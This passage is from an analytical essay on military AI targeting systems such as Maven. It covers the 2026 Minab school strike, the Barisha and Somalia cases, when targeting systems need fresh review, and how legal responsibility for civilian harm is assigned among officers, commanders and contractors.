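Officers can game most of these numbers once they know about them. A reviewer who worries that her approval rate looks too high can reject a few harmless recommendations each week, and one who worries that her reviews look too quick can leave files open longer.

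None of the four measures shows whether the strikes hit the right people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current practice can make that kind of error faster. A headquarters could give a separate team 30 randomly chosen strikes a month to investigate using later imagery, hospital records and local witnesses. A random sample can include strikes that left nobody to complain, which an inquiry that starts from complaints will miss.

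Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may help the remaining staff read reports, but it cannot interview witnesses for them when they lack the time.

### When to review the system again

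Some events should trigger a new review even if every measure looks healthy.

After a model update, staff rerun the cases from the original tests and compare the results one by one. An update that fixes ten old errors and introduces ten new ones leaves the overall score unchanged, so staff would miss the change if they compared only the totals.

When a headquarters changes its AI supplier, it has to repeat the tests, legal review and training, and write a new list of known failures. The President ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's products as the Iran war was about to start, so any staff that had built its procedures around Claude faced this work at a very bad time.

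In a new theatre, a change in landscape can alter both the software's accuracy and the share of real targets among the objects it scans. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those models are years out of date, but their successors may still lose accuracy in new terrain.

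A system needs another review when it is put to a new use or its workload grows much heavier. For example, software tested for finding vehicles needs one before it is used to propose buildings, and a process designed to check 200 recommendations a day needs one when 600 start to arrive.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. It compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem.

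An enemy who knew of such a rule might exaggerate deaths to trigger it, and switching off a whole system could leave troops without warning of an attack. Pausing only the part under suspicion reduces both problems. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, Central Command could have continued using Maven to find mobile launchers while suspending attacks on fixed sites whose files nobody had checked for two years, since those sites would still have been there a week later.

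### What the public evidence establishes about Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, and nobody has published a complete list.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's finding that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a public website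 for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An analyst could have found at least some of this information online.

Video and satellite images indicate that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the cluster of buildings, and that there were at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence of this. In the summer he said, "I don't think it was us." The government has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. The physical evidence makes it very likely that America was responsible, even without the leaks from the Pentagon's inquiry.

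### What officials and companies say about it

The explanations come mainly from people who spoke anonymously. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials who said that the military's preliminary findings hold the United States responsible. Reports agree that the intelligence on the site was old. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officers are supposed to verify outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) with fresh imagery or data from a sister agency. The New York Times (2026) adds that the DIA had historically given Iran's navy low priority, which may be why nobody had updated the file.

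Three sources told CNN that staff had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

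AI's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Arms Control Association describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the site appeared on an AI-generated target list, but calls AI's role unclear. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much the person examined.

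Press accounts also blame "over-reliance on AI", which is hard to reconcile with the ignored warnings. If CNN's sources are right, staff received computer alerts to recheck the file, and doing so might have saved the children. Staff would then have trusted a software recommendation but dismissed the alerts, probably because rechecking the file would have taken longer than acting on the recommendation. Outsiders do not know whether the alerts came from AI or from a simple rule about the file's age.

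Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The New York Times says Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Both companies have an interest in giving these answers, but it is plausible that Amodei did not know, because Anthropic has no access to models on classified networks.

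The Pentagon has released none of its findings on the school strike. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April, and lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The elections were held on 3 November, and the report was still secret on 26 November.

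### Which records would settle AI's part

The public information fits at least three explanations. An analyst may have listed the building years ago, when it belonged to the base, in which case any staff would have attacked it with or without AI. Software may have picked it out of thousands of old entries and moved it up the list for the first day. Or people may have recognised that the entry needed checking but skipped the check to save time. More than one of these may be true.

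| Question | Record that would answer it | How the answer bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who first listed the site, and when? | The edit history of the target folder | An entry older than Maven would point to a human error that software inherited |
| Was it in the war plan before software ranked it? | Earlier versions of the target list | If so, staff might have struck it anyway |
| What did Maven display? | The saved recommendation, score and model version | A high rank based on old data would give the software a share of the cause |
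| Who saw the alerts? | The alert log, with names and times | Dismissed alerts would shift the fault towards the staff or their orders |
| What did the reviewers open? | File-access logs | A few seconds on a summary would support the charge of over-reliance |
| Does the software still recommend the site with correct data? | A rerun of the same version using current imagery | If it does, the model is faulty as well as the data |

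Press reports have done the least to answer the second question, which matters most for determining whether AI caused the deaths. If planners had chosen the site by hand in 2015 and never reviewed the choice, a ban on Maven would not have protected the school. The Pentagon could answer all six questions on a single page without revealing how its algorithms work.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Another case besides Minab is an attack in Syria in 2019. It opens *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's earlier years that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance equipment was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, near the village of Barisha, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home after a day at an olive press.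 Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

As far as outsiders can tell, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify who was inside. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. If they had been fighters coming to defend the compound, the same detection might have saved American lives. A system that detects more objects gives people more judgements to make, well or badly. A useful record of the night would therefore keep "vehicle detected" separate from "hostile" and state what evidence led the commander to conclude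 the second from the first.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

The investigation also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Manson says Maven's computer vision arrived there. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
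| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

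The higher toll per strike may be partly due to chance. One strike in seven is about 9 of 64, and one in five is about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. The figures are therefore consistent with the risk to civilians per strike having risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The number of strikes did increase, but Maven was not the only possible cause. The Intercept reports several others. The Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. It also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths. Maven may have contributed too, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but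 the totals don't show how much.

More detailed data might help separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. President Trump made the designation in March 2017, so the looser rules applied for about nine months without Maven. Comparing those months with 2018 would remove part of the problem but leave few strikes to compare. A much better test would match strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, in the same region and under the same rules. But Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI anywhere. According to the investigation, establishing AI's role from the available cases is close to impossible. Its headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI, is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the cause.

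### The case that AI can protect civilians

Supporters of military AI expect it to reduce civilian harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir gave no figures, and Airwars and The Intercept found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out what led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat with the wrong location, then attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software could compare the location in the threat report with the one the pilot had selected and raise an alarm if they differed. The study identifies where AI could help prevent such harm, but it does not show that AI has done so.

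Minab suggests that a program could also search satellite images of every site on a target list for new walls, separate entrances and play areas, and check the addresses against websites and maps. It would be worthwhile even if it were not very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 50 extra files to check, which would take about 12 hours at 15 minutes each. But the reported alerts at Minab show that warnings don't protect people if staff are allowed to dismiss them without looking. A target with an unresolved warning should come off the list until a named person clears it.

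Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for, and so do not get, features that prevent civilian harm. That would explain why both sides of the argument lack evidence. Armed forces have mostly bought AI to find targets, and its record at that task is weak evidence of how well it could find schools if they bought it for that purpose. The available accuracy figures are old and discouraging. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models have probably narrowed or closed that gap, but no comparable figures for them are public.

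A failure to protect civilians can also have causes other than AI. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had been working on a plan to prevent civilian deaths until Trump officials stalled it in 2025. Officials could revive that plan whatever they decide about AI.

### Who answers for an error

Command responsibility is a commander's legal duty to prevent and punish unlawful acts by their forces. To convict a commander for failing in this duty, a court generally has to find that subordinates committed a crime, that the commander had effective control over them and knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. This doctrine is hard to apply to a database error, because an analyst who honestly believed that a school was a naval building may have committed no crime, and a program is not a subordinate whom a court can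 try.

But commanders also answer for their own decisions, including whether they took the precautions the law requires. If a commander told the staff to skip re-verification alerts to save time, the commander would be at fault for that order, even if every analyst acted honestly. The UN mission that investigated Minab found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime or whether the attacker must have intended to hit civilians, so the reason staff ignored the alerts could matter a great deal.

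The designer's share of responsibility depends on what the company knew and told its customer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not escape from his helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A supplier that conceals its system's known weakness at recognising schools could therefore lose this protection. If the supplier discloses the weakness, the buyer has to deal with it, and investigators can examine any decision by officials to use the system without extra checks.

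In practice, people often blame whoever used the system last. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones," the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the years of automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

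An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status. An intelligence officer who approved the Minab target in a queue of 1,000 could easily face similar treatment, and the human in the loop would then serve mainly as someone to blame.

Santoro replies to Elish that military justice already grades fault. American military law distinguishes neglect of duty from wilful dereliction, and negligent homicide from manslaughter and murder. A court must ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, so an officer who had 90 seconds and a file with no visible error would have a strong defence. Fault can also extend up the chain of command. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members, including a general. It charged none of them with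 a crime because it judged the attack unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, considered this response inadequate.

Santoro is right that nobody needs a new theory of guilt for an officer who approves targets unread. But grading works only on people whom military courts can reach, which usually excludes the engineers and the civilian officials who bought the system. It also depends on logs. Without them, investigators can easily prove who signed but can barely reconstruct who set the pace, dismissed the alerts or left the file unchecked for ten years, and blame will fall on the officer who signed, as Elish predicts. A record that names the person responsible for each of those choices gives that officer a fair chance to defend herself.

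Investigators need candid witnesses, but people who fear prosecution say little. After serious aircraft accidents, the US Air Force therefore holds two inquiries. In the first, investigators look for causes and promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to punish them. In the second, investigators gather evidence for legal purposes and normally publish their report. The same arrangement would suit a strike like the one at Minab. The first group could tell other headquarters within weeks to recheck their old files, without waiting for a decision on guilt, and the second would be obliged to give the families an answer.
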